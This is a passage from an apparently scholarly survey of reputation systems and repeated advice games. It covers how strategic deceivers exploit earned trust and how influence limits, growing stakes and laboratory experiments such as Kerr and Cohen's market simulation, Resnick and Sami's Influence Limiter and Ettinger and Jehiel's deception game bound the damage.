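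This is a much stronger reply, because a listener can't tell from a clean record how likely a deceiver is to lie at this particular decision. Listeners may not even be trying to estimate that. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) reports three studies based on the ideas that people discount others' opinions in favour of their own and that they form reputations for their advisors. A person who discounts all advice out of attachment to their own view may happen to lose less to a deceiver, but will also waste good advice.

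But misjudgment alone doesn't justify the same cap on every decision. A cap reduces expected gains and losses in the same proportion, so the listener should take the advice in full if it is worth taking on average and ignore it otherwise. The case for a cap is strongest when the listener's estimates are worse for large decisions than for small ones. A patient deceiver tends to cause this, because on small decisions the listener gets plenty of practice judging an advisor who is telling the truth.

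Some losses also can't be made up later, but the formulas above add up gains and losses as if a good year could always follow a bad one. Suppose an investor stakes everything on each of ten tips in turn, and each tip has a one in ten chance of being false. A true tip doubles the money and a false one wipes it out. The average outcome is more than 350 times the starting sum, but the investor has a 65% chance of ending with nothing, in which case exposing the liar doesn't help because there is no money left to invest.

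A Bayesian listener who took ruin into account would stake less on each tip even without a cap. But the right amount still depends on q, and an investor who puts q at 0.01 when it is 0.1 will stake too much. A fixed cap limits the damage from that mistake. It can be based on the largest loss the investor could survive, which is usually easier to estimate than the chance that an advisor is lying.

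## 2007 to 2016: limits on influence that are earned by past accuracy

An online seller can collect good ratings on cheap items, then take payment for an expensive one and never send it. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) warned that internet sellers could "build a reputation quickly, with the intent of cashing it out". Unlike a corner shop, an internet seller can do well for a while without repeat business because it has so many strangers to sell to. *Attacks and Defences*, an eCampusOntario textbook chapter on trust systems, describes a seller who makes many small sales that meet or exceed expectations, makes one huge sale, leaves with the money and returns under a new name.

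A fixed cap on every purchase would limit the loss but also keep honest sellers of expensive goods out of the market. Several computer scientists therefore designed limits that rise with a good record. The difficulty is stopping a deceiver from gaining more by exploiting a higher limit than it gave up to earn it.

### Cheating strategies in a simulated market

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested five published rating systems against sellers who cheat with a plan, whereas researchers usually tested such systems against sellers who cheat at random. Their simulated market had 100 buyers, 750 sellers and 1,000 products, and ran for 1,000 days. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed the strategy under test. Each buyer needed up to five products a day, mostly cheap ones, and learned 14 days after paying whether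 the seller had cheated.

All sellers charged the same price for the same product. An honest seller kept a quarter of the price as profit, while a cheat sent nothing and kept it all, so one fraudulent sale earned as much as four honest ones. Kerr and Cohen made cheating harder in other ways, by having buyers always report truthfully and letting every buyer see all the reports in systems that used them.

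The five systems judge sellers differently:

- Tran and Cohen's system uses only the buyer's own experience.
- The Beta Reputation System counts the honest and dishonest sales that all buyers report.
- TRAVOS relies on the buyer's own experience if there is enough of it, and otherwise asks other buyers.
- Yu and Singh's system does much the same, but also keeps track of how uncertain the buyer is.
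- Basic Trunits, which Kerr and Cohen designed themselves, makes sellers put up units of trust as security for each sale, in proportion to its price. An honest sale earns more units, and a dishonest one forfeits the units put up.

The table gives the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's profit, over the second half of the run.

| System | Cheats at random | Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | Always cheats, then opens a new account |
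|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% | 5,573% |
| Beta | 63% | 126% | 229% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% | 310% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% | 263% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% | 292% |

Four of the five systems made honesty more profitable than cheating at random, but only Basic Trunits made it more profitable than being honest on small sales and cheating on large ones. Sellers who used the second strategy kept their ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a set minimum, so they never had to leave the market. The Beta system gives a seller with 98 honest sales and no dishonest ones an estimated honesty of 99%, whether the sales were of pencils or cars. Basic Trunits resisted the strategy because it adjusts a seller's standing in proportion to the price of each sale.

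Kerr and Cohen chose the cheats' settings arbitrarily and didn't try to improve them, so a determined cheat could probably have done better. But two thirds of the sellers in their market were cheats, and the percentages would be different on a site where most sellers are honest. They answer that cheats will become common wherever cheating is profitable.

Weighting by price still left sellers ways to cheat. Basic Trunits gives each new seller some units to start with, and cheats who kept opening new accounts made almost three times an honest seller's profit. Kerr and Cohen call another weakness surplus trust: a seller whose sales stay steady earns more units than it needs, and can cheat with the spare ones without harming its honest business.

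### A reputation stated as a sum of money

In *Relating Reputation and Money in On-line Markets*, a Microsoft Research report, Swaminathan, Cattelan and colleagues (2008) propose replacing the seller's score with a dollar amount. They argue that if fraud is a sudden change in the behaviour of a seller who seemed honest, predicting it is an ill-defined problem, so they calculate a sales limit instead. If the goods on offer are worth no more than this limit, a seller who cheats on all of them and disappears will have made no profit from joining the market.

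The limit is the seller's deposit plus the fees paid on past sales, such as the marketplace's commission. The prices of the goods don't count toward it, because a seller could fake sales to friends or invented customers but would still have to pay the fees. After a fraud, the limit falls by the full price of the item.

Swaminathan and colleagues put eBay's fees at about 5% of the price. A seller with $20,000 of honest sales would have paid $1,000 in fees and so have a limit of $1,000, which a $500 deposit would raise to $1,500. If this seller then took $1,400 for goods that never arrived, the deposit would refund $500 and the buyers would lose $900. The seller would have spent $1,500 on the fees and the lost deposit, $100 more than the amount stolen.

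This should deter someone who opens an account in order to commit fraud. It does less to deter an established seller who is thinking of retiring, because that seller can't get the old fees back by staying honest and has already made ordinary profits on the sales that generated them. The limit also burdens honest newcomers. Someone who wants to sell a $10,000 car must either leave a deposit of that size or have already sold $200,000 of goods. To ease the burden, the report lets the buyer and seller in a completed sale share the credit for its fees, so that whichever of them is selling at the time can use it. This can double a seller's limit, but if one of them commits fraud, the other may lose credit too.

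Swaminathan and colleagues collected data on about 10 million real transactions, worth more than $270 million. Negative feedback rose steeply once the value of a seller's goods on offer exceeded the limit by more than $1,000. At an excess of about $30,000, it was more than ten times as common as at an excess below $1,000. But negative feedback is an imperfect measure of fraud. The report cites a study in which 41% of disputes against sellers arose from inaccurate descriptions, and sellers with a lot of expensive stock may have more demanding customers.

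### How the Influence Limiter works

The fees a seller has paid don't show whether anyone benefited. Paul Resnick returned to the problem with Rahul Sami, and in 2007 they proposed the Influence Limiter, an algorithm that measures how much an advisor has helped. It is meant for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict whether a user will like a film or a book. Their paper, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, explains that these systems attract manipulation. For example, people could pay to have their articles rated highly on the news site Digg.

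The algorithm keeps a running total for each rater:

1. It records the prediction for the user just before and just after the rater's rating arrives.
2. When the user has tried the item and rated it, the algorithm calculates the error of both predictions. The rater's contribution is the amount by which the rating reduced the error, or a negative number if it increased the error.
3. It adds the contribution to the rater's total.
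4. On the next item, it scales back the rater's effect on the prediction so that the rater can do no more harm than the total so far plus a small allowance, c/n.

Here n is the number of false identities that the system must withstand, and c is the most damage they may do between them. (Elsewhere c stood for credibility.)

Suppose the system puts the chance that a user will like a film at 0.7, and a rater moves it to 0.8. If the user likes the film, the right answer was 1, so the squared error has fallen from 0.09 to 0.04 and the rater earns 0.05. If the user dislikes it, the error has risen from 0.49 to 0.64 and the rater loses 0.15. A second rater who agrees with 0.8 changes nothing and earns nothing, so a group of false accounts can't all take credit for the same good advice.

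A rater who earns 0.05 on each of 40 items has a total of 2.0. If c/n is 0.1, this rater can do at most 2.1 of harm on the next item, however large the item is. After doing that much harm, the rater has no influence left, and the user is 0.1 worse off than if the rater had never existed. A group of n such raters can leave the user worse off by at most c.

This guarantee doesn't depend on how many raters are honest. Unlike the listener in Sobel's model, the Influence Limiter doesn't need an estimate of how likely a lie is. It also gives a deceiver who cares only about total net harm no reason to wait, because that harm can't exceed 0.1 whether the lie comes first or after 40 truths.

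Resnick and Sami expect that limiting the damage will remove the incentive to attack, but some attackers want something more specific than to harm the user. For example, a film studio loses nothing by rating its rivals' films accurately, so it can build up influence that way and then use all of it to promote one bad film of its own. The studio gets what it wanted even though the user is hardly worse off overall.

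### Why the stakes must count on both sides

Resnick and Sami can add up the errors because one bad film harms a viewer about as much as another. The squared error on a single film can't exceed 1, so a rater with a reputation of 2.1 is not restricted at all. If decisions differ in importance, the listener must multiply both the contributions and the possible harm by the stakes.

Suppose an advisor reduces the squared error by 0.05 on each of 40 decisions with stakes of 0.01. The help is worth only 0.02 in total. The next decision has stakes of 1,000, and the allowance is 0.1.

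| What the listener multiplies by the stakes | Limit on real harm at the next decision |
|---|---|
| Neither contributions nor harm | 750, the full cost of a believed lie |
| Contributions only | 120 |
| Harm only | 2.1 |
| Both | 0.12 |

Weighting only the harm by its stakes lets a deceiver do 2.0 of harm after giving 0.02 of help. The deceiver could repeat this with more trivial truths and do as much damage as it liked. Weighting both help and harm by their stakes limits the total harm to the help it gave plus the allowance.

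A listener can apply the same limit in the advice game. Suppose an advisor whose current limit is 2.1 sends a message about a decision with stakes of 32. The listener would choose 1/2 without advice, and can move towards the message only until a lie would make them lose 2.1, which happens at a distrust of 0.44. If the message is true, the listener gains 1.9. Believing it completely would gain them 8 if it were true and lose them 24 if it were false.

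Capping the stakes by partial exposure does worse here. To keep the possible loss to 2.1, a listener who believes the message completely can apply it to only 2.8 of the 32, and then gains 0.7 if it is true. Because the error is squared, the first small step from 1/2 towards a message gains nearly as much if the message is true as it loses if the message is false, whereas complete belief risks three times what it can gain. Limiting how far the advice moves an action is therefore better than following the advice fully on a small part of the stakes, but it is possible only when the action can vary by degree, not when the decision is all-or-nothing.

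### What honest advisors lose

The Influence Limiter also restricts honest newcomers, so some of their good advice is lost. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater, over all the items they ever rate, is O(log(n/c)), meaning that it grows no faster than the logarithm of n/c, apart from a constant factor. Guarding against many more false identities therefore increases the loss fairly little. With c fixed at 1, the bound on each honest rater's loss is only about twice as high for a million false identities as for a thousand.

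The advice game shows a similar pattern. The table below gives the results of a new calculation for an advisor who is always truthful and advises on decisions with stakes of 1. A listener who trusted this advisor completely would gain 0.25 on each decision.

| Allowance, c/n | True messages needed before complete trust | Total value the listener gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 1.14 |
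| 0.001 | 11 | 1.96 |

At first, each true message roughly doubles the harm the listener will risk. Making the allowance ten times smaller therefore delays complete trust by only about three decisions.

In 2008, Resnick and Sami proved that no other method can do much better. Any equally robust recommender system must, in the worst case, discard Ω(log(n/c)) of information from each genuine rater, where Ω means at least that order of magnitude. The proof uses false raters who guess at random. If 1,000 of them guess whether a user will like each film, about one will probably get the first ten right by luck. An informed newcomer may have the same record. A system that denies influence to the lucky guesser must also deny it to the newcomer until both have rated enough films for it to tell them apart. With a million guessers, this takes about twenty films instead of ten.

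The logarithm is less reassuring if one decision is much larger than the rest. Suppose c/n is 0.1 and an advisor speaks on 20 decisions with stakes of 1 each, then on a key decision with stakes of 32. If the advisor is honest, a listener who trusts it completely gains 13, and a listener who uses the earned limit gains 8.3. Nearly all of the difference comes from the key decision, because accurate advice on 20 small decisions can't justify much trust on such a large one.

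But when a deceiver waits for the key decision, a listener who uses the earned limit loses only 0.1, compared with 19 for one who trusts completely. The limit does better than complete trust unless more than about 80% of advisors are honest, and better than ignoring all advice even if only one advisor in 80 is honest.

But the calculation assumes that the listener can safely lose earlier gains. Resnick and Sami deliberately limit net damage instead of the damage on any single item, because a fixed limit would waste more information from honest raters. An advisor who has told thousands of small truths could therefore do great harm at once. A listener who couldn't survive that also needs a fixed cap, and should use whichever of the two limits is lower at the time.

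### When new identities are free

If the number of possible false identities is unlimited, so is the amount of information that the system must discard. Resnick and Sami conclude that a recommender system can't be both useful and robust against an unlimited number of false identities. IGERT's *Game theory to analyze online recommender systems*, a summary of the project at the University of Michigan, gives the amount of information discarded to resist n false accounts as about log n for each genuine rater.

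Basic Trunits had this problem in Kerr and Cohen's market. The units it gave new sellers work like the allowance c/n, and cheats could collect them as often as they liked by opening new accounts. Kerr and Cohen also found that extra accounts raised profits even for sellers who never cheated. If a buyer chooses at random between ten offers, a seller who posted nine of them from different accounts gets the sale 90% of the time. Sellers who did this made three to five times as much profit as other honest sellers under all five systems.

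A new identity must therefore cost at least as much as the harm it allows. The Microsoft report's deposits meet this condition. eCampusOntario suggests a waiting period, a starting reputation of zero, or a fee that the site returns once a new user has behaved well. All of these also burden honest newcomers.

The marketplace design *Bazaar* instead calculates how much trust can flow to a seller through the network of past successful transactions. A thousand false accounts that have traded only with each other still depend on the same few links to real traders, so the design strictly limits total fraud however many accounts a cheat creates. In a test on records from a real marketplace, it limited fraud and rarely hindered honest users.

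### Strangers who may never meet again

Resnick and Sami's method works best when the same rater advises the same user many times. In a large market, two people may deal with each other only once. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, offers a protocol for this situation. An earlier version of the paper, Christiano (2014), describes the protocol at greater length.

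In each round, a user has a chance to deal with another user or a resource, such as a film or a merchant. If either side refuses, both get 0. If they go ahead, each gets a payoff between −1 and 1, or between −ρ and ρ in the 2014 version. The protocol is designed to let honest users do almost as well as if they had known who the other honest users were and dealt only with them.

With N users and k rounds per user, the honest users' total shortfall is O(ρNk^(2/3)), so each dishonest user adds a shortfall of order ρk^(2/3), which grows more slowly than the number of interactions. If k becomes 1,000 times larger, the limit on the shortfall becomes only 100 times larger, and the limit per interaction falls by nine tenths. The guarantee holds even if most users are dishonest and work together. It also holds for every group of honest users at once, so people with different tastes can share one system.

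The protocol keeps a table with a probability for each pair of users, which determines how often they may deal with each other. Every probability starts at 1. After each payoff, a learning algorithm calculates which probabilities to lower and which to raise, and the protocol adjusts them slightly in that direction. It never lowers a probability to zero, so it keeps getting some evidence about everyone. Because it learns about whole groups, two strangers can decide whether to deal with each other even if only a long chain of acquaintances connects them.

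Some dealings leave one user better off and the other worse off, as when one does the other a favour. The protocol tracks these in a digital currency. Christiano found that manipulators could attack simpler currencies by doing too many favours, hoarding the currency and leaving honest users without enough to trade. His solution makes each unit more valuable to a user as that user's balance falls, so nobody runs out.

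A dishonest user can do more damage here than under the Influence Limiter, where the net harm from each false identity always stays below c/n. Christiano accepts this weaker protection to cover people who rarely meet twice. He also proves that no protocol can reduce the damage below order ρk^(1/2) per dishonest user, because honest users need at least that much experience to identify the dishonest ones.

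The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. In Christiano's main example, one user can give up 1 to do another a favour worth slightly more than that on average. The favour sometimes fails by chance, and the recipient can't tell this from cheating. Suppose a favour is worth 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, and half of all users are honest. Even if the constant hidden in the formula were 1, it would guarantee honest users a net gain only after about 14,000 rounds per user. This is a worst case, so the protocol may do much better in practice.

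The limit on the damage is also proportional to ρ, the most that anyone can gain or lose in one interaction. If ρ were 1,000 times larger, the limit would be 1,000 times higher. The protocol therefore assumes that stakes are capped, an assumption that Christiano later carried over to AI.

Christiano lists several other limitations. The protocol needs identities that users can verify, and it handles interactions only one at a time. It doesn't always give honest users an incentive to follow the rules. It can also only accept or reject a proposed deal, which is little help to a buyer who wants to know which of several hundred merchants is best.

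### Harm that the running total misses

The Influence Limiter scores only the immediate change that a rating causes, and the main gap Resnick and Sami admit is that a rating can also mislead later predictions. Recommender systems use ratings to learn which people and items are alike, and because the usual algorithms are well known, an attacker can work out what the system will learn.

Suppose an attacker's accounts give high ratings to both a popular film and an obscure bad one. The system may then predict that people who like the first will like the second. When an honest user later praises the popular film, the system recommends the bad one to that user's friends. The attacker's accounts may have lost very little on their own ratings, and the running totals don't count the later mistake against them.

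Resnick and Sami also mention selection bias as a problem for future work. The algorithm can score a rating only if the user eventually tries the item. A false warning about a good film may keep the user from seeing it, and then nobody discovers the lie. A false recommendation is more likely to be discovered, so an attacker who knows this will prefer criticizing good films to promoting bad ones.

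In the advice game, each decision depends on a separate fact, so an advisor can't use one report to mislead the listener's later predictions. Real decisions are often connected. A spy service could truthfully report that a division has moved north, knowing that the other side will take this as a sign of an attack there. When no attack comes, the report is still accurate, and a listener who keeps a running total of accuracy will have given the service credit for it.

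## 2020: stakes that start small and grow

The Influence Limiter sets the stakes according to an advisor's measured accuracy. Atakan and colleagues studied stakes that follow a planned schedule. Two parties have a fixed total at stake, and one of them decides how much of it to settle in each period. In this model, the listener's motives are unknown, while everyone knows what the advisor wants. The results therefore have to be adapted to the case of a deceiving advisor, and some of them don't carry over.

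In one example, a manufacturer knows the demand for a product and recommends a price to a retailer, who may share the manufacturer's aims or prefer a different price.

### A listener with a hidden bias

As in the advice game, only the advisor sees whether the state is 0 or 1. The advisor wants the listener's action to match the state. An unbiased listener wants the same, but a biased one wants to overshoot by b. Each side loses the squared distance between the action and its own target, multiplied by the stakes. After each period the listener learns the state and the advisor learns what the listener did, so a listener who overshoots reveals the bias.

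The advisor may lie to correct for the bias. Suppose the bias b and the state are both 1. If the advisor reports 1, a biased listener chooses 2, which is too high by 1. If it reports 0, a biased listener chooses 1, which is what the advisor wants, but an unbiased listener chooses 0, which is too low by 1. The advisor therefore does better by lying if the listener is more likely than not to be biased.

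Let q now stand for the probability that the listener overshoots. In state 1, the truth costs the advisor qb² on average, and a lie costs q(b − 1)² + (1 − q). The advisor prefers the truth as long as

q ≤ 1/(2b).

This limit is 1/2 when b is 1 and 1/4 when b is 2. If q is above the limit, the listener learns nothing from the advisor's messages. If b is 1/2 or less, the advisor can always be truthful.

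### How much to leave for later

Suppose there are two periods, and δ is the share of the total stakes left for the second. A biased listener who behaves well in the first period misses their own target by b, which costs them (1 − δ)b². If they overshoot instead, the advisor stops informing them. Their best guess in the second period is then off by 1/2, which costs δ/4. The two costs are equal when

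δ* = 4b²/(1 + 4b²).

For b = 1, this puts 20% of the stakes in the first period and 80% in the second. The biased listener then loses 0.2 whether they behave well or overshoot. For b = 2, the split is about 6% and 94%.

If the share left for later is smaller than δ*, the second period isn't worth waiting for, and every biased listener overshoots immediately. When biased listeners are common enough to push q above the limit, the advisor foresees this and gives no useful information in the first period either.

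Putting a larger share of the stakes in the last period is wasteful because it exposes more of the total to biased listeners, who always overshoot when they have no future advice to lose. It also makes good behaviour in the first period too attractive. Biased listeners cannot all behave well at first, just as Sobel's deceivers cannot all wait, because if they did, the advisor would still be too suspicious to tell the truth in the second period. When too much is at stake later, some biased listeners will overshoot early only if the advisor's later messages are partly unreliable, since that makes a clean record less valuable.

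The table gives a new calculation from these formulas for b = 1, with 60% of listeners biased. The calculation assumes that the two sides communicate as well as the schedule allows.

| Share in first period | Share in second period | Advisor's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.56 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.74 |

With the 20/80 split, a third of the biased listeners overshoot in the first period. Those who overshoot make up 20% of all listeners, well below the limit of 50%, so the advisor tells the truth. Exactly half of the listeners with a clean record are then biased, which is right at the limit, so the advisor can be truthful again.

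The schedule is the same whichever side sets it. It also works if only the listener's stakes grow and the advisor's follow a fixed pattern, because its purpose is to give the biased party a reason to behave.

### More periods, and a very large last one

With more than two periods, each period's stakes are 4b² times those of the period before, where b measures the conflict of interest. The stakes quadruple when b is 1 and grow sixteenfold when b is 2. With a larger conflict of interest, the stakes therefore start smaller and grow faster.

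When b is below 1/2, the order reverses and the largest stakes come first, because small future stakes are enough to deter a small temptation. Atakan and colleagues admit that this case is less convincing, because the advisor would rather keep talking to a mildly biased listener than carry out its threat to go silent. Kivinen and Kuzmics found the same weakness in threats to stop listening.

Atakan and colleagues plot an example with ten periods, b = 1 and a 90% chance that the listener is biased. Every biased listener behaves well for the first six periods, which together carry only 0.4% of the stakes. Some overshoot in the seventh, and in each of the last three periods the advisor faces a 50% chance that a listener with a clean record will overshoot. The probability that such a listener is unbiased rises from 10% at the start to 50% by the last period, which carries 75% of the stakes.

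Both sides prefer to spread the total over as many periods as possible, if neither loses anything by waiting. This matters most when the listener starts with a bad reputation. With b = 1 and two periods, the advisor can be truthful from the start only if at least one listener in four is unbiased. With ten periods, about one in a thousand is enough.

Extra periods help little when the listener has a better reputation. In the example with 60% biased listeners, the advisor's loss falls from 0.56 with two periods to 0.53 with three, and hardly falls further with more. The last period still carries at least three quarters of the stakes, however many periods there are.

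### Why not find out at once?

In the 60% example, forcing biased listeners to reveal themselves at the beginning would leave the advisor worse off, with an average loss of 0.75 compared with 0.56 on the growing path.

Both sides want to communicate, even when the listener is biased. Per unit of stakes, the advisor loses b² if a biased listener knows the state and b² + 1/4 if the listener has to guess. But once the advisor is sure that the listener's bias is large, it slants its reports, and the listener stops believing them. Exposing the bias therefore ends communication that both sides value, and it removes the listener's reason to behave well.

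Unbiased listeners don't gain from early exposure either. In the period when all biased listeners overshot, the advisor would tell nobody anything useful. When the stakes start small and grow, an unbiased listener gets the truth in every period except perhaps the first.

The idea of starting small comes from work on partnerships. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who jointly set the stakes, neither knowing whether the other will cooperate or betray. In Watson's later *Starting Small and Commitment*, the partners also start small, but good and bad types separate quickly, unlike the listeners in the 2020 model.

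### When the advisor is the suspect

Some of this logic also applies to a deceiver in the advice game, because the schedule of stakes determines how much a clean record is worth to them.

The case for steep growth doesn't apply to an advisor who may be a deceiver, because the reward for good behaviour is different. A biased listener who behaves well earns truthful advice, which the advisor is glad to give. A deceiver instead earns the chance to tell a bigger lie, and the listener bears the whole loss. The listener also loses nothing by exposing a deceiver early, since the two had no common interest to preserve.

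The next table shows how this affects a listener who understands the deceiver's strategy. Half of all advisors are honest, and the total stakes are always 1. A listener who could recognize the honest advisors would gain 0.125 compared with having no advice.

| Schedule | Listener's gain |
|---|---|
| One decision | 0 |
| Two decisions, 20% then 80% | 0.028 |
| Two equal decisions | 0.035 |
| Ten decisions, each four times the last | 0.042 |
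| Ten equal decisions | 0.106 |

With ten equal decisions, every deceiver has lied by the end of the third, as in the earlier three-decision example. The listener can then safely trust any remaining advisor with the other 70% of the stakes. On the steep path, deceivers wait for the last two decisions, which carry 94% of the stakes. A little growth does no harm, and the best split between two decisions is about 42% and 58%, though it's barely better than an equal one.

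If the listener can split a large decision into separate pieces, a flat cap of one tenth produces ten equal decisions. Otherwise, the cap removes part of the stakes from the advisor's influence, whereas stakes that start small and grow let the advisor influence the whole value of the relationship.

A flat cap can also remove the incentive that a growing path relies on. Capping the second period of the 20/80 schedule at 20% makes the stakes of the two periods equal, so biased listeners overshoot immediately. The uncapped schedule prevents this by putting more at stake in the second period, but nothing deters betrayal in that period because it is the last. In the 60% example, two listeners in five reach the second period with a clean record and then overshoot on 80% of the total stakes.

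### Agents who want to keep their jobs

Many advisors under suspicion have more to gain from the relationship than a final lie. Baghirov and Giritligil (2021), in *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction*, studied an employer who hires an informed agent for up to three periods and can dismiss it after any of them. As in the advice game, the informed party is the one under suspicion, but it acts for the employer instead of just giving advice. A good agent matches its action to the state. A bad agent always prefers action 1, which suits the employer half the time. One agent in ten is good.

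For each unit of stakes, a bad agent gains 1/3 from its preferred action and loses 2/3 from the other. Choosing action 0 when the employer needs it therefore lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and getting its way in the next period gives it 1/3. The agent is indifferent if the stakes triple each period. If they grow more slowly, it has too little reason to behave well. With faster growth, it would always behave well if that guaranteed another term, and the employer would learn nothing from its record.

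Baghirov and Giritligil tested four schedules online, with 20 people in each. The table shows how often bad agents chose action 0 in the first period when the state was 0, together with the employer's predicted payoff.

| Growth in stakes per period | Good behaviour, predicted | Good behaviour, observed | Employer's predicted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | −0.027 |
| Doubling | 22% | 32% | 0.002 |
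| Tripling | 89% | 49% | 0.022 |
| Quadrupling | 89% | 81% | 0.013 |

The players responded to the schedule, but no bad agent chose action 0 in the last period. That period accounted for 57% of the total stakes when stakes doubled each period and 76% when they quadrupled.

The evidence on earnings is weaker. Baghirov and Giritligil simulated payoffs from the players' choices and found that employers did significantly better with doubling or quadrupling stakes than with equal ones. Tripling should have been best, but its advantage over equal stakes wasn't significant in the full sample. Employers also kept the agent on in 65% of cases after an action that only a bad agent had reason to take. Growing stakes work only if employers dismiss agents who behave badly, which many of these employers didn't do.

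The schedule of stakes also depends on who sets it. *Managing Reputation Incentives* (Nicat, 2022) analyzed a similar relationship in which the employer sees the agent's action but never learns whether it was right. An employer who is suspicious enough starts with small stakes and raises them gradually, whereas an agent who can choose prefers to take the highest stakes first, while it is sure of the job.

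A good agent has a further reason to start with large stakes. If little is at stake later, the employer needn't worry that the agent is acting to protect its reputation. Nicat gives the example of a lawyer who starts with a big case because, in a minor one, a client might suspect the lawyer of caring more about reputation than about winning. So a request to start with something important is not in itself a sign of bad intentions.

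Starting with small stakes has the drawback that Morris identified. Under the schedule the employer prefers for an agent it badly distrusts, even a good agent takes the action that improves its reputation when the facts call for the other one. The employer accepts this because bad agents also behave better while little is at stake.

These schedules assume that the employer sees every action. In *Under Suspicion*, Kolb and Madsen (2023) considered an agent who may secretly damage an organization again and again, with only some chance of detection each time. If the organization can commit to a policy in advance, it does best to raise the stakes gradually while it distrusts the agent, then in a single jump once it trusts the agent.

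## 2010 to 2021: the deceptive tactic tested in the laboratory

Sobel's listener understands how a deceiver plans its lies, and so do the employers in the models of growing stakes. By contrast, some players in Ettinger and Jehiel's *A Theory of Deception* (2010) know how a certain kind of person behaves on average, but not how that behaviour changes from one situation to the next. Ettinger and Jehiel also tested the theory in Paris, on students who played a twenty-period version of the advice game.

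### Listeners who know only the average

An early version of the theory, *Towards a Theory of Deception* (2005), explains the idea with the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven young kids. The mother goat tells her kids they can recognise the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. They turn him away twice, and each time he learns which sign they recognised. On his third visit he has a soft voice and floury white paws, and they open the door. A white paw is usually good evidence that the visitor isn't a wolf, but it is worthless once the wolf knows the kids are checking for it.

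The paper's other example is the belief that someone who looks you in the eye is unlikely to be a liar. Suppose that 20% of people are sincere and always make eye contact. The rest are manipulative and make eye contact only when they have something to gain, which is in one encounter in ten. Over all encounters, eye contact raises the chance that a person is sincere from 20% to 71%. But everybody makes eye contact when something is at stake, so in those encounters the chance is still 20%. The 71% figure would be higher, and so more misleading, if those encounters were rarer.

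People tend to explain behaviour by the kind of person they are dealing with and pay too little attention to the situation, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, recalls how the 2010 article applied this error to a house sale. The seller admits to small faults in the heating, which makes the buyer more willing to believe that somebody else is about to make an offer.

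In the advice game, a coarse listener knows the share of honest advisors, h, and knows that deceivers lie half the time on average, so this listener expects random liars. After a clean record, the listener's distrust in period k is

d(k) = (1 − h)(1/2)ᵏ / [h + (1 − h)(1/2)ᵏ⁻¹].

With h = 0.2, distrust falls from 0.40 in the first period to 0.33, 0.25, 0.17 and then 0.10 in the fifth. The stakes don't appear in the formula, so distrust keeps falling even if the fifth decision is by far the largest. A deceiver who understands this will tell the truth in the first four periods and lie in the fifth.

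### The game in the laboratory

*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) describes the game and the early results. Ettinger and Jehiel kept adding sessions until 2019, by which time 417 people had taken part in the 23 main sessions. Most were undergraduates at the University of Paris 1, and 40% were majoring in economics.

A standard session had ten listeners and ten advisors. Eight of the advisors were human deceivers and two were computers that always sent true messages. In each of five rounds, the software paired advisors and listeners at random, and each pair played twenty periods with the payoffs of the advice game. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other, and both sides knew this from the start. After each period, the listener learned whether the message had been true.

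Deceivers could choose when to lie but not how often. The software required each of them to send 9, 10 or 11 false messages in a round, because the experiment was about the timing of lies and some people are reluctant to lie at all. Listeners knew that one advisor in five was a truthful machine and that the human advisors lied about half the time on average. Nobody told them that the human advisors earned money from listeners' mistakes.

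Other sessions changed one feature of the game at a time. In some, only 10% of the advisors were machines, the key period had a weight of 10, or the listeners knew how the deceivers were paid. In another version the game ended straight after the key period, and deceivers could lie as often as they liked.

### What Bayesian players would do

If everyone reasons correctly, the game has only one equilibrium. The table gives its published values for an advisor who has not yet lied.

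| Sessions | Value | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 5, 20% honest | Chance that a deceiver lies | 0.482 | 0.458 | 0.387 | 0.203 | 1 |
| | Listener's distrust | 0.386 | 0.309 | 0.204 | 0.083 | 0.354 |
| Weight 10, 20% honest | Chance that a deceiver lies | 0.466 | 0.425 | 0.329 | 0.128 | 1 |
| | Listener's distrust | 0.373 | 0.290 | 0.181 | 0.058 | 0.420 |
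| Weight 5, 10% honest | Chance that a deceiver lies | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.479 | 0.435 | 1 |
| | Listener's distrust | 0.447 | 0.403 | 0.334 | 0.237 | 0.404 |

With these numbers, a deceiver is equally willing to tell its first lie in any of the first five periods. In the standard game, for example, lying in period 4 earns 1 − 2(0.083), or about 0.83, more than telling the truth. Waiting for period 5 is worth 5 × [(1 − 0.354)² − 1/4], or about 0.84, the same apart from rounding.

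The share of deceivers who should use the deceptive tactic is the product of their chances of staying truthful in each of four periods. It is about 14% in the standard game. It rises to about 18% when the key period has a weight of 10, because waiting becomes more attractive, and falls to about 7.5% when 10% of advisors are honest, because a clean record is then less convincing.

Not all deceivers can wait, and the same reasoning limits how many can. Deceivers with clean records cannot outnumber honest advisors at the key period, so at most a quarter of deceivers can use the tactic when 20% of advisors are honest, and at most a ninth when 10% are.

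### What people did

In the standard sessions, 28% of human deceivers used the tactic, twice the predicted share and slightly above the upper limit. Over the first five periods, deceivers who used it earned 361 points on average, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier. The difference remained statistically significant (p < 0.01) when the analysis treated each of the ten sessions as a single observation. If both sides had reasoned correctly, every strategy in use would have been equally profitable.

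By the key period, an advisor with a clean record was slightly more likely to be a deceiver about to lie than to be a machine, so the best response was to ignore the message. Yet average distrust after a clean record fell slowly from 0.33 in period 1 to about 0.29 in period 5, with no jump at the key period. Listeners became much more trusting only afterwards, and by period 9 their average distrust was 0.11. Once they had caught an advisor in a lie, their average distrust was 0.475, so they did understand what a lie meant.

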